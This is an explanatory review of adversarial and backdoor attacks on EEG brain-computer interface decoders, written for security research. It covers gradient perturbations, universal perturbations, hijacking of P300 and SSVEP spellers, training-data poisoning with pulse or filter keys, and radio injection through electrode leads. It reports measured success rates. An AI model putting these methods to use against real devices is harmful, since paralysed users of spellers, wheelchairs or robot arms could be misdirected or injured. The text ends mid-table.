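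In the P300 data, only one flash in six showed the awaited image, so a decoder that always output "no P300" would be right about 83% of the time. Zhang and Wu therefore also averaged the accuracies for the two labels, which gives such a decoder 50%. By this measure, EEGNet fell from 79.2% to 22.0%, so the attack did far more than make it predict the more common label.

On the P300 task, the white-box results are close to what reversing every answer would produce. EEGNet was wrong on 18.3% of the unaltered trials and right on 19.5% of the attacked ones. On the error-response task, the reversal appears to have been complete for two decoders when they were tested on people absent from the training data. DeepConvNet's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 32.8% and ShallowConvNet's from 67.5% to 32.5%, and each pair adds up to 100%.

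Two common design choices did not stop the attack. Zhang and Wu trained the P300 decoders on averages of ten trials. EEGNet classified 95.7% of these averages correctly, but only 4.3% after they perturbed the average and 24.6% after they perturbed each of the ten trials before averaging. They also tested a motor-imagery decoder that first converts the EEG into a spectrogram, a map of its frequencies over time. The conversion is differentiable, so they could still trace the loss back to the original voltages. The attack reduced this decoder's accuracy from 74.2% to 20.4%.

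### Attacking the signal that reports a mistake

The MIT drilling robot used an error-response decoder as a veto. An attacker who changed such a decoder's output from "error" to "no error" could disable the veto, and the opposite change could make a robot stop repeatedly for no reason.

Using recordings from a spelling task, Zhang and Wu showed that small perturbations can cause both mistakes. No robot was connected, and the feedback appeared on a screen at a known moment. Error responses to a moving machine are harder to decode. In live use, the MIT decoder was barely better than chance, so an attacker would have had little accuracy to reduce. The threat will grow if these decoders become good enough for engineers to rely on them as a safeguard.

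### Attacking a decoder through a substitute

A black-box attacker has to build a substitute model's training data from the target model's outputs. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced this technique.

Zhang and Wu adapted this substitute-model attack to EEG. Their simulated attacker fed recordings from one or two people to the target model and trained a substitute on the labels it returned. The attacker then shifted every recording by 0.5 along the signs of the substitute's gradient, labeled the shifted recordings with the target, and retrained the substitute on the enlarged set. After two rounds, the attacker used the substitute to compute perturbations for trials from the other people. When the substitute and the target were both EEGNets, these perturbations lowered the target's accuracy from 75.7% to 39.6% in the P300 task and from 76.7% to 31.1% in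 the error-response task.

This procedure requires many queries to the target, because each round doubles the training set. In *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jiang, Zhang and Wu (2019) sought more informative queries. They took two trials with different labels and repeatedly halved the distance between them, using the substitute to decide which half contained the boundary. They then moved sideways from the point they reached, to keep the new trials from clustering, and queried the target for their labels.

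With 400 initial trials and 400 synthetic ones, the new method lowered EEGNet's accuracy in the P300 task from 73.8% to 54.9%, compared with 62.4% for the older method. However, the older method lowered accuracy more when the substitute was EEGNet and the target was DeepConvNet. Playing 800 one-second signals into a device in real time would take about 13 minutes, so the number of queries is not much of an obstacle if the device accepts artificial input.

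Perturbations transferred least well between ShallowConvNet and the other two networks. In the black-box error-response test, perturbations computed from a ShallowConvNet substitute lowered EEGNet's accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.1%. Zhang and Wu found a possible reason in the P300 perturbations. Those computed from EEGNet had most of their energy between 3 and 5 Hz in the first 0.8 seconds. Those from DeepConvNet were somewhat more spread out, and those from ShallowConvNet covered all times and frequencies almost evenly.

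Similarity between perturbations cannot fully explain why they transfer between models, because it would help equally in both directions. In the gray-box motor-imagery test, perturbations computed on a ShallowConvNet substitute cut EEGNet's accuracy from 67.1% to 35.5%, but those computed on an EEGNet substitute cut ShallowConvNet's only from 75.2% to 61.3%. Zhang and Wu mention that the same objection appeared in earlier research on transfer.

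An attack can even work better when the attacker lacks access to the target model. When EEGNet decoded error responses from people absent from its training data, the white-box attack reduced its accuracy to 39.0%, while perturbations computed on a DeepConvNet substitute reduced it to 32.6%. This is likely because DeepConvNet predicted the true labels more often. The attack pushes each trial away from the predicted label, which is more often the true label when the model is more accurate.

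Zhang and Wu also tested the perturbations computed for the networks on an older type of decoder that combines xDAWN spatial filters with a comparison of covariance matrices. On averaged P300 trials, its accuracy across the two labels was 89.3% without an attack and 77.8% with random noise. The perturbations lowered it to between 55.0% and 69.6%. The lower figure is close to chance, but none of the perturbations reversed this decoder's answers as they did the networks'.

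The older decoders are still vulnerable, because an attacker can also compute perturbations for them directly. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) rewrote a decoder of this type in software that calculates gradients, then used the gradients to attack it.

Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step perturbations transferred somewhat less well between image classifiers than one-step perturbations. So although projected gradient descent is the better test of a decoder whose parameters are known, it is not necessarily the best attack on a decoder whose parameters are unknown.

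### When the decoder outputs a number

Some decoders estimate a quantity instead of choosing a label, and a robot can use such an output as a speed or a position. There is no boundary to cross in this case, so even a small perturbation changes the output a little. If *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on are the slopes of the output with respect to each input, the largest shift within the budget is roughly

ε × (|*g*₁| + |*g*₂| + …)

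Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, were the first to attack EEG decoders of this kind. They tested a linear model and a small neural network on each of two tasks. The first was to estimate how drowsy 15 people were during a driving experiment, and the second was to predict how quickly 17 people would respond to a visual signal. For both tasks, the decoders used the strength of the EEG in two frequency bands, 4 to 7 Hz and 7 to 13 Hz.

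They set out to raise the output *g*(*x*) by at least *t* = 0.2. The average outputs without an attack ranged from 0.24 to 0.54, so this was a large change. Their loss measures how much of the required increase is still missing:

max{*g*(*x*) + *t* − *g*(*x*′), 0}

The first method lowers this loss in up to 25 small sign steps and keeps each change within a budget, much like projected gradient descent. The second searches for the smallest perturbation that achieves the increase. It takes longer, but in the driving task its perturbations were about a third as large. Both methods succeeded close to 100% of the time, while random noise of similar size never did. Perturbations computed for the neural network also shifted the linear model's output considerably, and vice versa.

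How much a shift of 0.2 matters depends on how accurate the decoder was without the attack. When the training and test data came from the same person, the typical error was 0.13 to 0.18, so the attack's shift was larger. For people absent from the training data, the typical error was already 0.21 to 0.24. The shift was no larger than an ordinary error for them, but it was always in the direction the attacker wanted. If the output set the speed of a robot arm, random errors would partly cancel over time, while a constant push would keep moving the arm further from its intended position. Meng and colleagues did not test this, because neither task involved a moving machine.

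### The trial has to end first

All these attacks need the complete trial because the gradient depends on the whole window. The right change to the first sample can depend on voltages recorded a second later. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019) named this as a limitation of Zhang and Wu's method, along with the need to compute a new perturbation for every trial. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to attacking a voice command, where the attacker must record the entire command before designing the disturbance, but by then the smart speaker has already heard it.

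Wu and colleagues note that the attacker must also know exactly when the trial starts and deliver a different perturbation to each electrode's channel.

How much timing matters depends on the attacker's access. Malicious software just before the decoder could hold the finished window, compute the perturbation and pass on the altered version after a short delay. But someone who controls that software might be able to replace the robot's command directly instead of fooling the decoder. An attacker who disturbs the signal while the electrodes are recording it cannot change the beginning of the trial later.

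## Can a disturbance prepared in advance force a chosen command?

An attacker who disturbs the EEG during recording cannot wait for the complete trial before computing the disturbance. The simplest solution is a universal perturbation, a fixed disturbance that the attacker computes from old recordings and adds to every new trial from the first sample. To work on trials the attacker has not seen, it must rely on something in the decoder that stays the same from trial to trial.

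### One disturbance for all trials

Against a linear decoder with two commands, a disturbance prepared in advance works as well as one computed for each trial, because the same pattern of signs is best for every trial. The matched perturbation in the earlier example would make the decoder output "right" on almost every trial, whatever movement the user imagined.

In a neural network the slopes differ between trials, so the attacker has to find a compromise. Liu and colleagues look for the perturbation that minimises

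average over *i* of ℓ(*x*ᵢ + *v*) + α · *C*(*v*), with |*v*(*c*, *t*)| ≤ ε for every channel *c* and moment *t*

The *x*ᵢ are training trials, and ℓ measures how far the attacker is from the goal. *C* penalises large perturbations, for instance by adding up their squared values, and α sets the weight of that penalty. The two forms of the attack differ only in ℓ:

- **Targeted:** ℓ = −log *p*ₖ(*x*ᵢ + *v*), where *p*ₖ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the attacker's chosen command *k*. Minimising ℓ makes that command as probable as possible.
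- **Untargeted:** ℓ = log *p*ᵧ(*x*ᵢ + *v*), where *y* is the label that the decoder gives the unaltered trial. Minimising ℓ makes that label as improbable as possible.

The search starts with *v* = 0. Each step averages the gradient of the objective over a batch of trials, moves *v* slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and cuts off any value beyond ±ε. Changes that help on most trials accumulate over these steps, while those that help on some trials and hurt on others largely cancel in the average. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 500 passes through the data and ended the search earlier if success on a separate set of trials stopped improving.

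They compared this with an older method from image research, which goes through the examples one by one. If an example is still classified as before, the older method uses DeepFool to add the smallest extra change that flips it. The new method usually lowered accuracy more. On P300 trials, for example, it lowered ShallowConvNet's accuracy from 80% to 20%, while the older method lowered it to 46%.

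### How often the chosen label appeared

Liu and colleagues used the same three tasks and three networks as Zhang and Wu but allowed perturbations two to four times as large (ε = 0.2). The table shows the percentage of all test trials that received the attacker's label. These trials came from people whose data was not used to build either the decoder or the perturbation.

| Task | Attacker's label | EEGNet | DeepConvNet | ShallowConvNet |
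|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor imagery | Left hand | 98.2 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Motor imagery | Right hand | 98.5 | 92.4 | 94.4 |
| Motor imagery | Feet | 99.9 | 96.6 | 98.2 |
| Motor imagery | Tongue | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Error response | Bad feedback | 99.8 | 99.1 | 97.4 |
| Error response | Good feedback | 99.7 | 99.8 | 98.9 |
| P300 | No P300 | 96.3 | 94.2 | 89.0 |
| P300 | P300 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 83.1 |

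Without an attack, EEGNet assigned each of the four imagined movements to between 15% and 32% of trials. Liu and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair controlled by such a decoder, where an attacker could turn nearly every command into "forward".

In motor imagery, part of the effect needs no clever design. Random noise with the same maximum amplitude made EEGNet label 54% of trials "tongue", up from 25%. It also lowered EEGNet's accuracy from 61% to 47% when the training and test data came from the same person. The reason is probably that these decoders rely on the strength of brain rhythms. If *s* is the filtered brain signal and *v* the filtered disturbance, the power that the decoder measures is the average of

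(*s* + *v*)² = *s*² + 2*sv* + *v*²

An attacker who knows the whole trial can use the middle term by matching *v* to the rhythm's cycle. The cycle starts at a different point in each trial, so the middle term averages out for a disturbance prepared in advance. Such a disturbance has to work mainly through *v*², the power it adds, and random noise also adds power.

The untargeted results look like those of Zhang and Wu, but the decoders failed in a different way. EEGNet's accuracy across all flashes in the P300 task fell from 81% to 17%, while its average accuracy over the two labels fell only to 50%. It had labelled almost every flash as a P300, which is right for one flash in six. Zhang and Wu's trial-by-trial attack had reversed most answers, pushing the same average down to 22%. A universal perturbation cannot reverse every answer, but it can impose a single one, which is enough for an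 attacker who wants a robot to make a particular movement.

With no size penalty, the amplitude of these perturbations on the P300 data was between a fifth and a sixth of the signal's, which is not especially faint. Penalising their squared values reduced it to about a tenth or an eleventh, and the average accuracy of the attacked networks rose only from 17.2% to 17.9%.

### What happens when the attacker knows less

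To test transfer, Liu and colleagues computed perturbations on a substitute model trained on the same data as the target. For motor imagery decoders trained and tested on the same person, perturbations from all three kinds of substitute lowered EEGNet's accuracy from 61% to between 31% and 34%. ShallowConvNet was again harder to attack through a different model. A perturbation computed on EEGNet lowered its accuracy only from 74% to 64%, while one computed on a second ShallowConvNet lowered it to 27%. Transfer was also weak in the error-response task, where DeepConvNet's accuracy fell from 69% but stayed at about 60% or higher with every substitute. Cong and colleagues point out that transfer studies often assume closely matched training data, which a real attacker may not have.

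Delivering a different waveform to each of 22 or more electrodes would be difficult, so Liu and colleagues also computed perturbations with one waveform for all channels. These still lowered EEGNet's accuracy from 81% to 47% on P300 trials and from 61% to 36% in motor imagery. ShallowConvNet's accuracy in motor imagery stayed at 74%, so for that decoder the attack depended entirely on differences between channels. Many EEG systems subtract the average of all channels from each channel, which would defeat this variant by removing the shared waveform.

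The other difficulty is timing, since an attacker may not know exactly when a trial starts or how long it lasts. Liu and colleagues removed the need to know this by computing short inserts that covered only some of the channels and part of the trial, and training them at random positions so that they would work anywhere. They tested each insert at 30 random positions in every trial. The inserts generally worked, but less well when they covered fewer channels and samples.

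### Typing the attacker's letter with a P300

Many interfaces for severely paralysed people let the user choose from an on-screen menu. Zhang and colleagues attacked two spellers, which are programs for writing with such a menu. In the P300 speller, 36 characters form a grid of six rows and six columns. The rows and columns flash one at a time, and the speller picks the character at the intersection of the row and column that evoke the clearest P300. Each row and column flashed up to 15 times, so one character could take up to 31.5 seconds.

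The attack makes the decoder detect a P300 where there is none. For every training flash without a P300, Zhang and colleagues used the decoder's gradient to find the direction in which to change the EEG so that the decoder would detect one. They scaled these directions to the same length, added them up, removed frequencies outside 0.1–15 Hz and kept the first 350 milliseconds. During spelling, they added the resulting template to the EEG whenever the row or column of the character the attacker wanted flashed, which is two of the twelve flashes in each round.

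The test used recordings from two people, with 85 characters from each person for preparing the attack and 100 others for trying it out. The figures below are percentages of characters, averaged over all 36 characters the attacker could choose.

| Person | Rounds of flashes | User's character, no attack | User's character, random noise | User's character, attack | Attacker's character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
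| A | 5 | 64 | 65 | 7.2 | 82.5 |
| A | 15 | 91 | 92 | 4.0 | 95.0 |
| B | 5 | 79 | 79 | 10.7 | 71.3 |
| B | 15 | 93 | 91 | 4.9 | 90.7 |

Random noise with the same energy as the template made almost no difference. Most of the user's remaining 4% is coincidence, since the user and the attacker want the same character in 1 of 36 cases (2.8%).

For person A, the signal-to-perturbation ratio over the whole trial was about 26 decibels. To convert decibels to amplitude, divide by 20 and raise 10 to the result:

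10^(26/20) ≈ 20

The perturbation's amplitude was about a twentieth of the signal's. Counting only the periods when the template was present, it was about an eleventh, a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 21 decibels.

Repeating the flashes is the usual way to make a P300 interface more reliable, but it also helped the attacker here. Each extra round gave the attacker another chance to insert the template, so the attack's success rate with person A rose from 82.5% at five rounds to 95% at fifteen.

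The results varied far more in a second group of eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. For this group, Zhang and colleagues used a slightly different recording setup and ten rounds of flashes. The attacker's character appeared in 74% to 100% of cases for four patients, but in only 44%, 22%, 17% and 3% for the others. The most resistant patient still spelled with 98% accuracy during the attack. Templates computed for one patient hardly worked on another, and Zhang and colleagues could not explain why.

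Liu and colleagues' perturbations worked on new people, but their tests used a single decoder for everyone, whereas each ALS patient had their own. This difference could explain the apparent contradiction if the perturbations exploit the decoder more than the person's brain signals. An attacker would then need a new perturbation for each user with a separately trained decoder.

The template also has to start at the same time as the right flash, and its success dropped quickly when Zhang and colleagues delayed it. Because the flashes come in random order, an attacker needs live information about what the screen is showing. Keeping that information secret might give partial protection.

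### Imitating a flickering target

In the SSVEP speller, 40 characters flicker at rates from 8 to 15.8 Hz in steps of 0.2 Hz. Its decoder uses canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that needs no training. For each rate *f*, the decoder creates a set of reference waves *Y*_f, made of sines and cosines at *f* and its multiples. It then looks for electrode weights *a* and wave weights *b* that make the weighted EEG and the weighted references as similar as possible:

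ρ_f = max over *a*, *b* of correlation(*a*ᵀ*x*, *b*ᵀ*Y*_f)

The speller outputs the character whose rate gives the highest ρ_f.

This decoder recalculates its weights for every trial, so the attacker has no fixed parameters to study. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by working with a simpler quantity that never exceeds the squared correlation. They used 40 recorded trials from each user to find a template that raised this quantity at the attacker's rate, and stopped when the signal-to-perturbation ratio reached about 25 decibels, where the perturbation's amplitude is about an eighteenth of the signal's.

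The templates were tested on the eight people, out of 35, for whom the speller worked best. Before the attack, the speller was right 80% to 90% of the time for these people. During the attack, it typed the character the attacker chose in 91% to 100% of trials for five of them, and in 75%, 58% and 17% of trials for the other three.

Magnified ten times, the template looks like a wave at the flicker rate of the attacker's chosen character. It adds a faint copy of the brain response that this character would have produced. This probably explains why SSVEP templates usually worked on other people too, and why they tolerated delays fairly well. The screen sets the same flicker rates for every user.

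Random noise of the same energy barely affected the speller, but a plain sine wave at a randomly chosen flicker rate lowered accuracy to between 48% and 84%, depending on the person. Wu and colleagues describe a later attack by Bian and colleagues that needs only the flicker rate of the desired character, not recordings of the user or access to the decoder. Adding a square wave at that rate changed the output to that character almost every time, wherever in its cycle the wave started.

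### From letters to destinations

Neither speller used a neural network. Zhang and colleagues chose older decoders because such methods dominate in practical spellers.

The decoder only identifies which part of the screen the user is attending to. The interface software then maps that part to a letter, a room or an object to pick up, so the same attack could work on a menu for a wheelchair or a robot arm. *A Systematic Review of Using Deep Learning Technology* lists robot and drone control alongside spelling among the uses of SSVEP interfaces, but notes that differences between users and surroundings make robots hard to control this way.

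A person who sees a wrong letter can delete it, and will probably stop using a speller that keeps producing them. Zhang and colleagues warn that the user of a wheelchair or an exoskeleton may notice a wrong command too late, and that an attacker could wait for a critical moment. They tested their attack on recordings of people using spellers, so no user could react to it and no machine moved.

### Teaching the decoder a secret signal

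An attacker who can also tamper with the training data can plant a backdoor. The attacker adds a pattern, called the key, to a few training trials and gives them all the same label. The decoder learns to associate the key with that label. It works normally until someone adds the key to a live signal.

Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a key that would be easy to generate and would not depend on timing. They chose a narrow periodic pulse:

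*N*(*t*) = *a* for *nT* ≤ *t* < *nT* + *dT*, and 0 for the rest of each period, with *n* = 0, 1, 2, …

*T* is the period, *d* is the share of the period during which the pulse is on, and *a* is the pulse's amplitude. With *T* = 0.2 seconds and *d* = 10%, the signal jumps by *a* for 20 milliseconds, five times a second. In one version of the attack, the pulse started at a random point in each poisoned trial, so that the decoder would learn to respond to it whenever it came. The attack still succeeded far more often than it did against a decoder without a backdoor.

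The attacker doesn't need to see the rest of the training data, only to know its format, its typical amplitude and what the labels mean. In the tests, all poisoned trials came from one person, and there were 5% as many of them as clean trials. For motor imagery, 202 poisoned trials labelled "right hand" were added to 4,032 clean ones. With EEGNet, a share of only 1% was enough for an average success rate of 80% on the P300 data, and about 4% gave 60% on the other two tasks.

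Meng and colleagues could also assign a separate key to each command. For motor imagery, the pulse stood for the left hand, a sawtooth wave for the right hand, a sine wave for the tongue, and a chirp (a wave whose frequency changes over time) for the feet. An attacker with a key for each command could steer a device instead of only triggering one movement.

The pulses varied considerably in size, and the largest used in motor imagery had an amplitude of half the EEG's standard deviation. Because it was on for a tenth of the time, it had 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of the signal's power, a signal-to-pulse ratio of 16 decibels. The usual filtering did not remove it. Subtracting the average of all channels would remove any waveform that is identical on every channel, whether a pulse or a universal perturbation, so Meng and colleagues also added the pulse to only 10% to 30% of the channels. This worked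 about as well as adding it to all of them, and sometimes better.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) published an earlier version of the study under the same title. It used twice the share of poisoned data and a motor imagery task with only two movements. With the largest pulses, EEGNet gave the attacker's label to 98% of trials in the P300 task, 91% in the error-response task and 87% in motor imagery. The motor imagery pulses in this version were very large, at 1.5 times the EEG's standard deviation.

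### A filter as the key

An attacker can also prepare a rule for computing the disturbance instead of a fixed waveform. In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) replaced the signal *x* with *Wx*, where *W* is a square table of weights. Each channel becomes a mixture of all the channels at the same moment, dominated by the original channel. Because the disturbance depends only on the current samples, the attacker needs neither the complete trial nor its starting time. But the attacker must get the filter into the system's signal processing.

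In the version without a backdoor, the attacker looks for the *W* that minimises

average over *i* of [−*J*(*Wx*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + α · (mean squared difference between *Wx*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ)]

where *J* is the decoder's loss. Meng and colleagues then searched for the largest α, and so the smallest distortion, that still reduced the decoder to guessing. In motor imagery, EEGNet's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 25.2%, while a random filter left it at 66.1%. The search did not aim for anything worse than guessing, so these results do not show how much damage a filter could do.

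The filters also transferred well between networks. In tests on new people, a motor imagery filter computed on any of the three networks cut the accuracy of all three to between 25% and 26.3%. As with the universal perturbations, the substitute network was trained on the same data as the target.

Meng and colleagues made the backdoor filter without optimisation, by adding random numbers to part of a table that leaves the signal unchanged. They passed 5% of the training trials through this filter, and the attacker later switches it on to trigger the chosen label. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of attacks on neurotechnology, notes that this adds another component through which an attacker could introduce a backdoor.

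The table compares the pulse results from 2020 with the filter results from 2024. In each pair of percentages, the first is for a normally trained decoder and the second is for one trained on poisoned data. All test trials came from people who were not in the training data.

| Key | Task | Decoder | Accuracy without the key | Attacker's label with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | P300 | EEGNet | 66.8 → 66.5 | 0.7 → 98.4 |
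| Pulse | Error response | EEGNet | 64.8 → 65.3 | 8.9 → 90.8 |
| Pulse | Imagery, two movements | EEGNet | 62.9 → 62.1 | 5.0 → 86.6 |
| Pulse | Imagery, two movements | Common spatial patterns | 54.4 → 50.1 | 0.7 → 37.5 |
| Filter | P300 | EEGNet | 63.0 → 60.5 | 4.6 → 98.4 |
| Filter | Error response | EEGNet | 66.0 → 65.1 | 20.7 → 92.0 |
| Filter | Imagery, four movements | EEGNet | 47.9 → 47.3 | 10.5 → 93.6 |
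| Filter | Imagery, four movements | Common spatial patterns | 42.5 → 41.5 | 15.5 → 98.2 |

Accuracy without the key barely changed in most cases, so a developer who tests the decoder only on ordinary recordings would have little reason to suspect anything. The largest drop in the filter experiments was from 81.5% to 76.9%, for a DeepConvNet P300 decoder trained on one person's data.

The older motor imagery decoder, which uses common spatial patterns, resisted the pulse better than the networks did, but in this test it was hardly better than guessing between the two movements even without an attack. It did not resist the filter, likely because common spatial patterns are based on how signals from the electrodes vary together, and the filter changes this.

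Backdoors were less reliable when the decoder was trained on only one person's data. In the error-response task, the filter's success rate with EEGNet was 46%, half its rate with many people's data. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the smaller training set. Five percent of one person's training trials is about 14, compared with 255 in the larger set.

Developers often use public recordings to obtain more training data, so an attacker can publish a poisoned dataset and wait for others to download it. Few people would notice the poisoning, since a few odd pulses look like ordinary interference. *Active Poisoning* (2024) studies this scenario and shows that the backdoor is more effective when the attacker chooses the trials to poison carefully rather than at random. Trained models can carry backdoors too. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* predicts that this risk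 will grow as more developers build on publicly shared EEG models such as LaBraM, and describes it as currently unaddressed.

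## Can an attacker disturb the signal without access to the software?

Nearly all the attacks described so far, including Zhang and Wu's "jamming module" and the filter that Meng and colleagues designed, need access to the signal after the converter has turned it into numbers. An attacker with that access could probably skip the decoder and send the robot a command directly.

### Why not just send the robot a command?

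Several known attacks on medical devices support this objection. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) lists wireless attacks that changed insulin doses and pacemaker settings without altering sensor readings. *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) warns of the same problem in systems with several wirelessly connected implants, where a forged message between implants could cause unwanted movement. An extortionist would not need to understand the decoder, because ransomware could block a prosthesis's control signals until the user pays, as the 2026 survey *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* describes.

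Disturbing the signal can be harder to trace than forging a command. If an attacker forges the command "open", the log may show that the decoder's output was "rest" when the hand opened. If the attacker disturbs the EEG instead, the log matches the movement, and the incident looks like one of the many errors that EEG decoders already make. An attacker could also shift the signal gradually over many sessions. According to the survey, EEG also changes over time without an attack, and existing detection methods cannot tell the two kinds of change apart. But an attacker who controls the whole computer can also falsify the log, and one who wants to cause a single accident may not care about being traced.

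Some disturbances enter the signal before there is anything to encrypt. Cryptography can show that nobody changed a number between the headset and the computer, but not that the voltage behind it came from the brain. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen stress that there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself. If a false voltage enters through an electrode lead, the headset will encrypt, sign and send it like any other.

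This matters more when the rest of the device is well protected. According to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, commercial wearable interfaces often lack signed firmware and reliable checks of a device's identity. The objection is therefore largely right about many devices in use today, because their software or wireless link would be easier to attack. Manufacturers can close those routes with existing methods, but the electrodes would still be exposed.

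### Where an attacker could get in

The survey covers weaknesses at each stage of the signal's path from the brain to the application. The table below lists the main ones in that order and adds the user's surroundings at the start and the link to the robot at the end.

| Point of entry | What an attacker could do | Would cryptography help? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and surroundings | Change what the user sees, and so the brain's response | No |
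| Electrodes, leads and amplifier | Add a false voltage or play back an old recording | No |
| Firmware | Install a version that alters the data | Yes, if the device accepts only signed firmware |
| Wireless link | Read or change the data, or pose as a trusted device | Yes |
| Phone or computer | Exploit a driver, a software library or the decoding program | Only partly, because the software has to decrypt the data to use them |
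| Cloud service | Use stolen credentials to reach the processing software | Only partly, for the same reason |
| Decoder updates | Replace the decoder with a malicious version | Yes, if the device checks who issued the update |
| Link to the robot | Forge or block commands | Yes, against forgery but not against blocking |

Playing back an old recording takes the least skill. The attacker records one session and later feeds it into the electrodes' inputs. This works unless the system checks that the signal is live or belongs to the current session, and many systems do not check. Imitating a brain signal takes a little more work, but the imitation needs to contain only the features that the decoder measures. According to the survey, one intercepted session contains enough information to imitate the most common kinds of features. Imitation is harder when the decoder also compares the timing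 of signals at different electrodes, because the attacker has to reproduce those relationships too.

Muscle interfaces have the same weak points. Szczesniak's *Frequency Interception and Manipulation Vulnerabilities in Myoelectric-Computer Interface Signal Transmission* examines the wireless link between EMG electrodes and a computer.

### How a radio wave becomes a false brain wave

Any wire can act as an antenna, including the lead between an electrode and its amplifier. The radio waves it picks up oscillate millions of times a second, far too fast for an EEG decoder to register directly, but they can still affect the decoder because amplifiers are not perfectly linear.

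An ideal amplifier multiplies every voltage *v* by the same factor. The output of a real one also contains a small amount of the voltage's square, along with higher powers:

output = *a*₁*v* + *a*₂*v*² + …

If the incoming radio wave is *v* = *A* sin(ω*t*), the squared term becomes

*a*₂*A*² sin²(ω*t*) = *a*₂*A*²/2 − (*a*₂*A*²/2) cos(2ω*t*)

The second part oscillates twice as fast as the radio wave, and filters remove it. The first part is a constant offset as long as the strength *A* of the radio wave stays the same. If the transmitter makes *A* rise and fall ten times a second, the offset rises and falls with it, and a 10 Hz wave appears in the recording. Simple AM radio receivers recover speech and music in much the same way.

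Software filters can't remove this wave because, by the time it reaches the software, it lies within the frequency range of real brain rhythms. Subtracting one electrode's signal from another's should cancel a radio wave that reaches both equally, but small mismatches between the two input circuits turn part of the shared interference into a difference between the signals, as Analog Devices' *RFI Rectification Concepts* (2009) explains.

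The same tutorial, written by a manufacturer of amplifier chips, describes tests with 20 mV of high-frequency interference. Some chips showed no measurable offset, and in others the offset was equivalent to less than 10 µV at the input. An EEG rhythm may be no larger than 10 µV. Low-power chips tended to be more susceptible, which is a disadvantage for battery-powered headsets.

Because the false signal is proportional to the square of the radio wave's amplitude, halving that amplitude at the amplifier reduces the false signal to a quarter. In open space the amplitude halves each time the distance doubles, so the false signal weakens quickly with distance unless the attacker uses a more powerful transmitter. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite an attack that injected voice commands into smartphones through their headphone cables. Increasing its range from two metres to four took five times the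 power.

In *Ghost Talk* (2013), Foo Kune and colleagues injected false heartbeats into cardiac devices. They used low frequencies that the devices measure directly, so the attack did not depend on the amplifier's nonlinearity. It worked from up to 1.67 metres away in air, but only from less than 10 centimetres when the devices were in salt water, which imitates the body. Electrodes on the scalp or forearm lack this protection because their leads are outside the body.

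A radio attacker could also send the command directly by targeting the wires that lead to a robot's motors. In an experiment that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen discuss, Selvaraj and colleagues made a small motor turn this way, but only in one direction and with one of its wires wound around the attacker's coil. Controlling a motor precisely from a distance remained an open problem. Electrode leads are an easier target because they carry signals of a few microvolts, which the amplifier then enlarges.

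### Taking over a speller and a drone

In *Brain-Hack* (Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma, 2023), a team at MIT tested radio injection on working EEG equipment: a research-grade device from Neuroelectrics, an open-source one from OpenBCI and a Muse consumer headset. The team took control of three interfaces, making a virtual keyboard type any character they wanted, crashing a drone, and making a meditation program report a false meditative state.

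The attack required no access to the software or the EEG data. According to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, it had a range of about three metres and worked through walls. Xu, a Harvard computer science student, wrote in a 2024 article about the experiment that distance and obstructions made the attack less effective.

The attackers showed precise control of the keyboard by typing any character they chose. Crashing the drone does not prove that they could have steered it, because one badly timed command may be enough to cause a crash. But a crash is far more dangerous than a wrong letter, and the drone attack affected a moving machine, whereas the experiments with digital perturbations used only recordings.

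The injected signal was probably not a small perturbation. According to the survey, a sufficiently powerful injected signal can completely override the user's own. An attacker who overrides the signal doesn't have to find a weakness in the decoder, only to know which pattern stands for a command and produce a convincing copy. Even a decoder that classified every genuine signal correctly and that no small perturbation could fool would still interpret a good copy as the command.

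A signal strong enough to replace the EEG is easier to notice than the faint perturbations used by Zhang and colleagues, which left the recording almost unchanged. The stronger signal changes the recording completely, although someone would have to look at the recording to find out. The two main replies to the objection rest on different experiments, because the faintest disturbances came from software and the one that entered through the air appears to have been strong.

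### Real interference, simulated patients

A few months before *Brain-Hack*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette measured how radio interference affects several kinds of classifiers. For *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, they placed the electrodes of an OpenBCI device on a watermelon, whose surface conducts electricity somewhat like a scalp. They transmitted radio signals from 1.04 metres away and recorded the resulting false signals.

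They then scaled these signals to a size similar to that of EEG recordings from a public collection, and added them to the recordings in software. The collection has 100 recordings of epileptic seizures and 400 others. Six detectors, five older classifiers and one convolutional network, had learned to recognize seizures from three quarters of the collection, and the rest was held back for testing. The table gives the percentage of test recordings that each detector classified correctly. The noise contains a random mixture of frequencies within a brain-wave band. Theta is 4 to 7 Hz, and alpha is slightly faster.

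| Detector | No injection | 10 Hz wave | 20 Hz wave | Theta noise | Alpha noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.2 | 47.2 | 20.0 | 67.2 | 94.4 |
| Support vector machine | 99.2 | 28.8 | 20.0 | 27.2 | 97.6 |
| Decision tree | 97.6 | 88.0 | 93.6 | 61.6 | 84.8 |
| Random forest | 99.2 | 83.2 | 93.6 | 20.0 | 77.6 |
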